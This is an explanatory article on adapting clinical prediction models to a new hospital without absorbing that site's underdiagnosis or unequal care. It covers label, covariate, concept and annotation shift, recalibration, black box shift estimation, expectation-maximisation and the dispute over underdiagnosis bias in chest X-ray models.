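# Adapting an AI System to a New Site Without Learning the Site's Harmful Practices

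## What changes when a system moves to a new site

A clinical prediction model is a formula or a trained neural network that uses what a hospital knows about a patient (age, symptoms, test results, a scan) to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use the result to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Developers usually train such a model on records from one or a few places, the source site, and other hospitals then want to use it. At the new place, the target site, patients may be older, the disease may be rarer, the scanners may come from another manufacturer, and doctors may order tests in different situations. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that such differences are so common that no single outside test can establish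 that a model works in general. They recommend that a hospital check a model locally before starting to use it.

When the check goes badly, the usual remedy is to adapt the model with local data. But those data reflect the hospital's own conduct. They record a disease only where a doctor looked for it and found it, and they show how patients fared under the treatment that hospital gave. Adaptation can therefore correct the model for real differences between the sites, but it is hard to do this without also building the hospital's omissions into the model.

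### One low number, two explanations

Suppose developers train a model at a hospital where 20% of the patients it assesses have a certain disease. At the target hospital, the records show the disease in only 10%. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a model from a place where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where the disease is rarer, so the obvious step is to lower the predictions.

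Whether that is right depends on what the 10% measures. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of people at a site who truly have the condition, but the records give the share who have a recorded label. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses Z for the true condition, which nobody observes directly, and Y for the label, which stands in for it during training. The disease may really be half as common at the target hospital, or it may be just as common and the hospital misses half the cases.

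The standard correction multiplies each patient's odds (the probability divided by its complement) by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which here is (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 0.44. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% drops to 16%, and no longer triggers an alert set at 20%. That is correct if the disease is truly rarer at the new hospital, but if the hospital misses half its cases, the patient's risk is still 30% and the correction suppresses a justified alert. The local records would seem to support the correction, because if the hospital misses cases at random, 15% of patients like this one have a recorded diagnosis, close to the corrected 16%.

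### Four kinds of shift

Researchers call any such difference between sites a dataset shift. Four kinds matter here. In the table, X stands for a patient's features.

| Shift | What differs between sites | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients, P(X) | The risk for a patient with given features, P(Z given X) | The new hospital serves a retirement town, but an 80-year-old with given test results runs the same risk in both places |
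| Label shift | The base rate, P(Z) | The features of people with, and of people without, the condition, P(X given Z) | Influenza is circulating in the new region, so a cough more often means influenza, which looks the same everywhere |
| Concept shift | The risk for a patient with given features, P(Z given X) | Nothing in particular | Care after surgery is better at the new hospital, so patients who look identical on arrival die less often |
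| Annotation shift | How staff turn a condition into a recorded label, P(Y given Z) | The condition itself | Two hospitals grade the same biopsy on different scales |

Authors draw the borders between these kinds of shift differently. Label shift also changes the risk for a patient with given features, which is why 30% became 16% above, but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Concept shift covers changes that a new base rate does not account for. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines it, for diseases that cause the features, as a change in the features of the sick or of the healthy while the base rate stays the same.

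Concept shift and annotation shift are even easier to confuse. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats annotation shift as roughly the medical counterpart of concept shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) counts changed diagnostic criteria as concept shift. The two look alike to someone who has only features and labels, because in both cases the same features go with a different label. But patients' actual prospects change under concept shift, while only the recorded labels change under annotation shift.

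In the opening case, the change is label shift if the disease is actually rarer and annotation shift if the hospital is missing cases. The remedy depends on which one has occurred, and an alarm that detects only that the data have changed cannot distinguish them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues for identifying the type of shift as well as detecting it, because a technique that works well with new scanners will fail when prevalence changes. Real moves often involve several shifts at once.

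### Measuring performance against local records

Four measures recur in the evidence on moving models between sites. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines them roughly as follows.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged but make them useless as estimates of risk. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome.

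The other two measures, sensitivity and specificity, need an alert threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag.

At a source hospital where 20% of patients are sick, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 160 sick people and 80 healthy ones among 1,000 patients. At a target hospital with a true base rate of 10%, it flags 80 sick people and 90 healthy ones, so most alerts are now false. Under pure label shift, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but the predicted probabilities are no longer calibrated. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.44 corrects them.

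Suppose instead that the target hospital has 200 sick patients per 1,000 but records the diagnosis for only half of them. The model again flags 160 sick people and 80 healthy ones. An evaluator using the hospital's records finds the diagnosis in only 80 of the 240 and counts the other 160 as false alarms, though half of those are sick people whom the hospital missed. Specificity appears to have fallen from 90% to 82%. An analyst who adjusts the model to eliminate the false alarms will remove some of the alerts that could have exposed the missed diagnoses. All four measures have this weakness because, in practice, evaluators compute them from recorded labels.

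### Ways of adapting, from least to most local learning

The smallest adjustment is to change the alert threshold and leave the model as it is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues insist that a threshold should rest on medical grounds. A threshold of 10%, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and a hospital can make that judgement without local labels. It may also have to consider how many alerts its staff can handle, which requires information about staffing but not about who receives a diagnosis. But if an analyst searches local records for the threshold with the best statistical score, the choice depends on the labels, including the wrong ones.

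Next comes the intercept, a single number added to every prediction on the log-odds scale:

new log-odds = a + original log-odds

In the opening example, a is the logarithm of 0.44, about −0.81. Lowering the intercept by 0.81 and alerting at 20% flags exactly the patients whom the original model puts above 36%. Raising the threshold to 36% would produce the same alerts, but lowering the intercept also lowers the risk that the doctor sees. Analysts normally set the intercept to make the average prediction match the recorded frequency, so a hospital's overall rate of missed diagnosis directly affects it. (Some methods estimate the new base rate from patients' features without local labels, under assumptions of their own.) The damage is limited because the change lowers everybody's odds by the same factor, so it cannot encode that doctors miss the disease mainly in women, or mainly in patients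 who do not speak the local language.

A second number, the slope, stretches or compresses the predictions:

new log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

As long as b is positive, the order of patients stays the same, so neither form of recalibration can change AUROC. A slope below 1 means that the original predictions were too extreme for the new site. The usual explanation is overfitting, where a model has picked up random noise in its training data, but missed diagnoses can also lower the slope. If a hospital misses half its cases at random, patients with a true risk of 30% appear in the records at 15%, and patients with a true risk of 80% appear at 40%. On the log-odds scale, the line through those two points has a slope of about 0.6. An analyst would naturally read this as overconfidence and lower the highest predicted risks, even though the model was right and the records were incomplete.

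Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights of individual features. With a neural network, developers continue training the existing model on local examples. With a regression model, statisticians re-estimate some or all of the coefficients, which they call revision. These changes can alter how the model ranks patients by risk and how it handles particular groups. If the hospital seldom tests people from one district, the adapted model can learn to associate that district's postcode with low recorded risk. Deleting the column for race or sex gives limited protection because a model can infer such groups from some medical images, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) points out.

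Fine-tuning starts from the source model, and a short run may stay close to it. Full retraining discards the source model and estimates everything from local data, so nothing learned elsewhere remains to offset the local pattern. Better algorithms do not help, since Jones, Castro and colleagues define dataset bias as what even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data, would reproduce.

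The lightest method is not the best one everywhere. If a symptom predicts something different at the new site, changing the intercept will not fix the model. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the advice on choosing an update method, all of it for regression models. Recalibration often suffices when sites differ little. Revision suits larger differences but needs more data, because it estimates more numbers. The paper also describes a formal procedure that compares the candidate updates and selects the most conservative one that significantly improves the fit.

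That procedure is a sensible way to protect against chance patterns in small samples, but it does not protect against a consistent bad practice, because it measures fit to the recorded outcomes. If a hospital consistently underdiagnoses one group, its records contain a strong, stable pattern. The more data the hospital supplies, the more firmly the test will favour a model flexible enough to reproduce that pattern.

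### What counts as a local harm

A local harm is a practice at a site that damages people and appears normal in the site's data, such as underdiagnosing or undertreating a group. A low base rate is not in itself a harm, and not every difference between groups is one. As a rough guide, Jones, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining a setting without the bias and asking whether the association would still exist. Age would still be linked to Alzheimer's disease, but a link between race and skin disease would disappear if it existed only because some patients cannot get into a dermatology clinic. The researchers concede that applying the guide takes ethical judgement and knowledge of the field, and later work has tried to turn it into exact causal criteria.

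Local harms reach a model by three routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Wrong labels are the simplest case: the patient had the disease, but the record shows none. Often this happens because nobody ran the test, not because somebody made a mistake. Castro, Walker and Glocker give the example of skin lesions, which doctors biopsy only if they already look suspicious, so laboratory results exist only for those patients. If a database counts everyone else as healthy, its errors will be concentrated among the people the hospital examined least. In principle, the hospital can fix this by testing a sample of the untested patients or having experts relabel old cases under one consistent policy.

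When a site provides unequal care, its labels can still be entirely correct. Suppose a hospital sees patients from one district late in their illness, and more of them die. A model that gives them a higher risk of death is well calibrated, and relabelling won't change that. Whether the prediction harms them depends on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital gives high-risk patients extra attention, the prediction helps them. But if it reserves a scarce operation for patients likely to survive it, people already harmed by late referral also lose the operation.

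Finally, the model itself can change the records used to update it. When an alert leads to effective treatment, some of the predicted deaths never happen, and the new records show patients with alarming features who did fine. Updating the model on those records can lower the predicted risk for similar patients and remove the alerts that were saving them. The underlying problem, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues explain, is that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. A worse case is the reverse, in which doctors withhold treatment because the model predicts a poor outcome, the patient does badly, and the prediction is recorded as correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that a model can show good discrimination or calibration after deployment while making patients' outcomes worse.

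## Estimating a changed base rate without local labels

In the opening example, the target hospital's records show the disease in 10% of patients. The true rate could be 10%, or it could be 20% with the hospital missing half its cases. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the imported model flags 17% of all patients if 10% are sick and 24% if 20% are. An analyst can therefore tell the two situations apart by counting alerts, without using local diagnoses, provided that sick patients look the same at both hospitals and so do healthy patients.

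Several methods based on this idea use labelled records from the source site but only patients' features from the target site. Missed diagnoses at the target therefore cannot lower the estimate, but errors in the source's diagnoses carry over. For example, if the two hospitals are alike in every respect and both miss half their cases, the estimate for the target will equal the source's recorded rate, which is half the true rate.

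### Why label shift suits diagnosis

All these methods assume label shift, in which only the base rate changes. Papers on the subject write the assumption as

p(x|y) = q(x|y)

where p describes the source, q the target, x a patient's features and y the condition. They generally take the source's labels to be correct, so their y is the true condition, called Z above.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defends the assumption for diagnosis on the grounds that diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak gives more people pneumonia, but it need not change what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. An analyst who assumed covariate shift instead would wrongly leave a coughing patient's estimated risk unchanged. The argument is weaker for prognosis, because predictors such as age and high blood pressure help cause outcomes such as strokes. A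 town may have more strokes simply because its residents are older.

Lipton and colleagues describe a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in January it predicts it in 5%. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed. But the 5% includes both true and false alerts, so the clinic still doesn't know how many patients are ill.

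### Working back from the alerts

Black box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues proposed, recovers the base rate from the share of cases the model flags. It uses the model's outputs and does not require knowing how the model produces them.

Because the model sees only a patient's features, its sensitivity and specificity carry over to the target under label shift. The patients it flags at the target are then some of the sick and some of the healthy:

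share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

The analyst knows the share flagged from the target and the sensitivity and specificity from the source. Only the base rate is missing, and rearranging gives it:

base rate = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

Suppose the source hospital has a base rate of 10%, and the model again has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 17% of patients there and 31% at the target hospital. The base rate at the target is therefore (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%. The disease is three times as common at the target, but the alert rate is less than twice as high because more than half of the alerts at the source were false.

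With more than two possible diagnoses, the same reasoning requires a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true condition, the share of patients to whom the model assigns each diagnosis. Multiplying this matrix by the target's base rates gives the rates of predicted diagnoses there, so multiplying those predicted rates by the inverse of the matrix recovers the base rates. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966, in work comparing a screening test with a reference test. The newer paper adds proofs of how the error behaves and shows that the approach works for images, which have too many features for older methods to handle well.

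The method rests on three assumptions. The first is label shift. The second is that every condition present at the target also occurs in the source data, because estimating the model's error rate for a disease requires labeled cases of it. The third is that the confusion matrix is invertible. For a single disease, this means the model must flag sick and healthy people at different rates. If it flags 40% of both, it flags 40% of everyone whatever the base rate, and the formula divides by zero.

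Analysts can check the third assumption at the source before collecting anything at the target. The assumption can fail when a condition is so rare that the model never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, or merging conditions that the model cannot separate. The model can be inaccurate, uncalibrated or biased, as long as the analyst has measured its error rates.

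### How many patients, and how good a model

An inaccurate model does have a cost, which appears in the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove. With high probability,

squared error ≤ (C ÷ σ²) × (‖w‖² log n ÷ n + k log m ÷ m)

Here n is the number of labelled patients from the source, m the number of unlabelled patients from the target, and k the number of conditions. The vector w lists the ratio of new to old base rate for each condition, and the error is the distance between the estimated and true ratios. C is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. σ measures how well the model separates the conditions, and it falls to zero when the model cannot distinguish two of them.

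Both samples have to be large. A million unlabelled patients at the target cannot make up for a sensitivity measured on 20 people at the source. Ignoring the slowly growing logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many patients at both sites. Larger shifts are harder to measure. Because σ is squared, a weak model also needs many more patients to reach the same error.

Ordinary sampling theory gives the margin of error for the two hospitals above. If the source measured sensitivity on 100 sick patients and specificity on 900 healthy ones, and the target supplies 1,000 patients, the estimate of 30% has a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points either way. If the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 55% instead, the denominator would shrink from 0.70 to 0.10, and chance variation among the target's patients alone would produce a margin of about 31 points. Reducing that variation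 to the better model's level would take nearly 60 times as many target patients.

The base rate of a rare disease is even harder to estimate. Suppose the true base rate is 1% and the analyst believes the specificity is 90% when it is really 89%. The model flags 11.7% of patients, and the formula gives a base rate of 2.4%, more than double the truth. Measuring specificity on 900 healthy patients would typically produce an error of about one point by chance alone. The formula can also give a negative base rate. If the model happens to flag only 8% of a small sample, less than the 10% the analyst would expect if every patient were healthy, the estimate is −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

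*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) traces this fragility to inverting the confusion matrix, which can turn small errors in the matrix into large errors in the base rates. The usual estimators return a single number, which hides the problem. Kimura's version treats both the matrix and the base rates as uncertain and returns a range for each base rate. It also links similar conditions, so that the estimate for a rare one can use information from the others.

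Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derive confidence intervals that also need no outcomes from the target. In 1,000 simulations, each with about 250 labelled and 250 unlabelled cases, they estimated the average of a continuous outcome at the target. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time. The mean squared error was 7 to 8% above that of an ideal estimator given the true change in the outcome's distribution. Intervals from a method that treated a wrong guess about the change as correct contained the true value only 22% of the time.

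### From a new base rate to a new risk for each patient

Once the analyst has the target's base rate, the odds correction from the opening example gives each patient's new risk. It follows from Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of disease are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the patient's features are of sick people than of healthy ones. Under label shift that ratio is the same at both sites, so only the base-rate odds need replacing, which gives the prior-odds formula:

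new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

At the target hospital in the example, the factor is (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 3.86. A patient whom the source model scores at 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3.86 gives odds of 0.96, or a risk of about 49%. This is the same change of intercept described earlier, but its size is now estimated from patients' features instead of the hospital's diagnoses. Unlike counting alerts, this correction requires the original 20% to be calibrated at the source, or the corrected figure will be wrong too.

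The factor can be large. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux has altered the lining of the gullet. The public training set contained 158 images with such changes and 2,937 without. The organisers scored the entries at a ratio of 1 to 100 to reflect routine surveillance. By the formula, a calibrated score of 50% at the training set's base rate corresponds to only about 16% at the surveillance rate. Eleven teams submitted final entries. Several entries ranked images well, but for most, only a small share of alerts were correct.

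### Expectation-maximisation

Counting alerts discards information, because a patient scored at 95% and one scored at 55% both count as one alert. The other main route uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published it in 2002, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out the steps:

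1. Start with the source's base rate as the guess for the target.
2. Correct every target patient's predicted risk with the prior-odds formula, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected risks. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 2 is the "expectation" step and step 3 is the "maximisation" step. When the predicted risks are correct, the procedure finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the base rate that makes the target patients' features most probable. It does not need to model the features directly, so it is practical for scans with millions of pixels.

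The two hospitals show how the estimate converges. Suppose the model gives only two scores, 47% to the patients it flags and 2.4% to everyone else, and these match the true frequencies of disease in those groups at the source. The first guess is 10%. At the target, where 31% of patients get the high score, the average risk is 16%. With 16% as the new guess, every patient's risk rises and the average becomes 22%. The following rounds give 25%, 28% and 29%, and the process settles at 30%. Black box shift estimation gave the same answer, as expected when there are only two scores. With finer scores the two methods can differ, and maximum likelihood can use more of the information from the same patients.

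That advantage depends on calibration. Suppose an overconfident model gives 90% to the patients it flags and 0.5% to the rest. At a hospital identical to the source, where the true base rate is still 10%, the procedure settles at an estimate of about 17%. The corrections barely move scores so close to 0 and 1, so the procedure ends up counting alerts and treating nearly all of them as true. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) makes the general point that with poor probabilities the procedure no longer approximates maximum likelihood, and that calibrating the model afterwards partly fixes this.

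A common way to calibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number to make its predictions less extreme. Alexandari and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They found that the average predictions still differed systematically from the true class proportions, even on new photographs from the same distribution. This error may matter more here than in most uses, because the procedure estimates the base rate from the average prediction. Their bias-corrected version adds a separate offset for each class. For a single disease, this amounts to the intercept-and-slope recalibration described earlier, except that the developers do it at the source, with the source's labels, so the target's missed diagnoses don't affect it.

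### What recent work adds

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the truth as the number of target patients grows, provided that the model's outputs distinguish the conditions and the model meets a strict form of calibration. Ordinary calibration compares predicted risks with actual frequencies separately for each condition. The strict form requires them to match among patients who share the whole list of predicted risks, for pneumonia, heart failure and every other condition the model considers. The two forms are the same for a model that predicts a single disease, because the risk of having the disease fixes the risk of not having it, so such a model needs only ordinary calibration at the source.

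Lecestre also proves that maximum likelihood tolerates some contamination, meaning target patients who resemble neither the sick nor the healthy patients of the source, such as patients with a new disease or scans from a broken machine. The bound on the squared error rises in proportion to the share of such patients, whatever they look like. With one disease and 1,000 target patients, the guarantee is about as good as for clean data if the share is well below 1%. The theorem supports an observation from experiments in 2002, where expectation-maximisation seemed more robust than the confusion-matrix method. But it only describes how the error shrinks. One constant in the proof is 2.1 million, so for a sample of 1,000 the bound is far too loose to serve as a margin of error.

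*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces the repeated averaging with a single pass through the patients (images in the paper's tests). The method first sets aside the cases the model is most confident about and uses the mix of their predicted classes as a provisional estimate of the base rates. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident. For each one, it corrects the probabilities with the current estimate, counts the most probable class, and updates the estimate before moving to the next case. Finally, it corrects all the cases with the final estimate and counts again.

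They compared this with expectation-maximisation and with a version of black box shift estimation regularised to limit extreme estimates. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under extreme simulated shifts, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. Each figure is the mean squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old base rates, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 50 shifts.

| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
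|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised confusion matrix | 5.27 | 5.03 | 4.66 | 4.07 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 14.06 | 9.53 | 3.16 | 0.89 |
| Incremental updating | 12.62 | 7.57 | 2.07 | 0.78 |

Vector scaling adjusts the scale and offset of each class separately. Counting the model's top predictions gave an error of 50.1. Calibration matters more than the choice between the two methods that use probabilities. The confusion matrix gives by far the most accurate estimates when the model is uncalibrated, but the least accurate when it is well calibrated. A hospital that has an imported model's error rates but cannot calibrate the model with source data would do better to count alerts.

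Incremental updating may not work for clinical risk models. It counts each person's most probable class, and for a rare disease that class may be "healthy" for everyone. In the two-hospital example, the highest score is 47%, so the method would count no patients as sick and estimate a base rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues state that the method needs an accurate model that is confident about most cases. A good image classifier fits that description better than a model predicting an uncommon illness.

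They also found that better base-rate estimates did not reliably improve the model's predictions. Under extreme shifts, correcting the predictions raised accuracy slightly but significantly lowered the average sensitivity across classes. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. The correction makes the model less likely to predict classes that have become rare, so it raises fewer false alarms for them but misses more true cases. A hospital with a fixed alert threshold faces the same trade-off when a disease is less common there than at the source.

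Most of this evidence comes from photographs and handwritten digits that researchers resampled to create a shift, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds that researchers have tested existing techniques mainly on fairly small datasets and have rarely considered training data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Disease data usually have this imbalance.

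Base rates also keep changing after a model is deployed, as influenza's does every winter. Lipton and colleagues point out that when the base rate is estimated from a moving window of recent patients, a longer window makes the estimate more precise but less current. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, apply black box shift estimation to each new batch of unlabelled data and keep adjusting the model. They prove a limit on how far its total loss can exceed the loss from using the best model for each period's true conditions. The limit is tighter when base rates change less.

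### Testing a proposed correction

A hospital with too few patients to estimate its own base rate may have a figure from elsewhere, such as a regional survey. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) offers a test of whether incoming outcomes support correcting the model to match that figure. The hospital must set the correction before the test begins. Then, for each patient whose outcome becomes known, it divides the probability the corrected model gave to that outcome by the probability the original model gave to it, and keeps a running product of these ratios.

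For example, correcting the base rate from 10% to 30% raises a patient's predicted risk of 20% to 49%. The running product is then multiplied by 0.49/0.20, or about 2.5, if the patient turns out to have the disease, and by 0.51/0.80, or about 0.64, if not. When the original model is right, these factors average exactly 1, so the product has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. Staff can therefore check the product after every patient and stop as soon as it passes 20. Checking and stopping this way would invalidate a conventional test.

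Choi tried the method only in simulations, with a continuous outcome. When the original model was right, the test wrongly confirmed the correction in 3.25% of runs within 200 observations. When a sizeable correction was right, the test confirmed it within 50 observations in 96.3% of runs, compared with 99.3% for a conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee fails if the original model is miscalibrated. Wrong confirmations rose to 36% when outcomes had twice the variance the model predicted, and to 91% when they had four times the variance.

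Even a valid confirmation means only that the corrected model predicts the incoming outcomes better than the original does. Another correction might do better. For example, if the true base rate is 20%, a correction to 25% could pass. Choi warns against reading the result as a measurement of the shift.

This test has a more serious limitation at a hospital that may be missing cases because, unlike the estimators above, it uses local outcomes. Suppose someone proposes lowering the base rate from 20% to 10% at the earlier hospital, which has a true base rate of 20% but records only half its cases. The correction lowers the estimate for a patient with a true risk of 30% to 16%, and such patients have a recorded diagnosis 15% of the time. The product therefore grows by about 6% per patient on average, and roughly 50 such patients are enough to confirm the wrong correction. The test can also miss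 a correction that is right. If the disease is three times as common at the target but doctors there record half the cases, the product for patients scored at 20% tends to shrink, and the test may never confirm the correction.

The remedy is to run the test on outcomes that do not depend on whom the doctors suspected. A hospital could test a random sample of patients for the disease and enter the results one by one. The sample would probably be small, which is the situation Choi designed the test for. In the simulations with only ten labelled observations, applying the true correction predicted better than estimating a new one from those ten.

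## What the data cannot reveal about why sites differ

In the two-hospital example, the analyst estimated a base rate of 30% at the target hospital by counting alerts, without using any local diagnoses. Suppose the hospital's records list the disease in only 15% of patients. The hospital may be missing half its cases. But the 30% estimate assumed label shift. If that assumption is wrong, the hospital may be missing no cases, and the model may be raising more false alarms than it used to.

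### Two worlds with the same data

In World 1, 30% of patients are ill and the hospital fails to record half of them, at random. The model works as it did at the source, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In World 2, 15% of patients are ill and the hospital records every one. Sensitivity is still 80%, but the model flags about 22% of healthy patients instead of 10%, perhaps because a harmless condition that looks similar on a scan is common in the region. Per 1,000 patients, the two worlds look like this:

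| What the analyst sees | World 1: missed cases | World 2: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recorded as ill: 120 | 120 ill | 120 ill |
| Flagged, not recorded: 190 | 120 ill, 70 healthy | 190 healthy |
| Not flagged, recorded as ill: 30 | 30 ill | 30 ill |
| Not flagged, not recorded: 660 | 30 ill, 630 healthy | 660 healthy |

The left-hand column is the same in both worlds, so any statistic computed from alerts and recorded diagnoses is also the same. Even unlimited data of this kind would not show which base rate is correct, so the base rate is not identifiable. Using the full scans instead of the alerts may not help, because World 2's healthy patients could include 150 people whose scans look exactly like those of the 150 missed patients in World 1.

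A patient whom the model flags has a 77% chance of being ill in World 1 and a 39% chance in World 2. Recalibrating to the hospital's records gives an estimate of 39% in both worlds.

Staff can find out which world they are in by re-examining patients whom the model flagged but the hospital did not record as ill. In World 1 about 63% of these patients are ill (120 of 190), and in World 2 none are. If ten of them, chosen at random, all turned out healthy, World 1 would be practically ruled out. Real hospitals probably have both some missed cases and some extra false alarms, so the exact share matters. Re-examining 100 patients would measure a share of 63% to within about 9 percentage points. Staff should also re-examine some patients whom the model did not flag, since 30 of the missed cases in World 1 are among them. The re-examination has to use a test that doesn't repeat the hospital's original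 mistake.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a target that supplies features but no labels. They study models that list every diagnosis still plausible for a patient, with a guarantee that the list includes the true one for, say, 90% of the people with each diagnosis. They construct two targets with exactly the same mix of features, where a certain group of patients has a disease in one target but not in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two targets, so a method without target labels must allow for both possibilities, and its lists are longer than necessary in one of them.

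A labelled sample from the target site solves the problem. By the paper's formula, a useful 90% guarantee for ill and for healthy patients, held with 95% confidence, requires at least 42 labelled patients from each group. At a base rate of 10%, a hospital would have to test about 420 randomly chosen patients to find 42 who are ill. The proof does not rule out label-free methods where label shift, or some other known link between the sites, holds.

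Tests that only detect change depend on assumptions in the same way. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, built a test that uses predictions on unlabelled cases and stays valid even when the predictions are poor. If the features of ill people and of healthy people have stayed the same, an alarm means the base rate has changed. If the mix of people has stayed the same, an alarm means the risk for given features has changed. The analyst has to know which of these assumptions holds before running the test.

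### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a well-known study of bias in medical imaging. They trained models on three public collections containing 707,626 X-rays in all, and counted a patient as underdiagnosed when the records listed a disease but the model predicted "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the largest collection, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. For the same groups, the models less often made the opposite error of predicting disease in patients whose records listed none. The researchers argued that random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the models must be underdiagnosing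 these groups selectively.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in patient mix and disease prevalence would produce the same pattern. A new base rate leaves a model's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, as explained earlier, but here a single model learns from all groups at once, and it may be able to detect from an X-ray that a patient is young. In CheXpert, another of the collections, "no finding" applies to 7 to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14 to 21% of women under 40. A model that learns this will give young women higher scores for "no finding". With one threshold for everybody, it then classifies more of them as healthy, including more who are ill, even if every label is correct.

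Annotation shift could also produce the gap, if doctors overlooked disease more often in some groups and the model learned to do the same. Developers can deal with differences in prevalence or patient mix by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but Bernhardt and colleagues see relabelling the images as the most effective remedy for annotation shift, and perhaps the only one.

They also objected to the test data, which the original study had split off at random from the same collections and which therefore had the same errors. A model that has learned to overlook disease in one group will agree with labels that overlook it, and may show no gap at all. A fair model will find disease in patients the records call healthy, and the evaluation will count those findings as mistakes. World 1 is a case of this, since a model that works perfectly well there appears to have a false-positive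 rate of 22%. If the test labels are instead correct, then so are the training labels, which came from the same source, and the model cannot have learned underdiagnosis from them. (It could still do badly on a group for other reasons, such as having seen few examples.)

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and might contain the bias they were studying. They also reported that a different measure, the share of ill people among those the model classified as healthy, tended to favour women and younger patients, which they attributed to differences in prevalence. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. Their objection leaves the measured gap in place but its cause unexplained. An ill patient sent home because of the model's error is harmed whatever the cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix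 the model.

In a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) called for studies of this kind to account for confounding factors. *Nature Medicine* published the original team's reply to Bernhardt and colleagues the same year. The disputed measure has remained in use. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applies it to newer models and reports a gap of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, whose disease rates one would expect to be very different.

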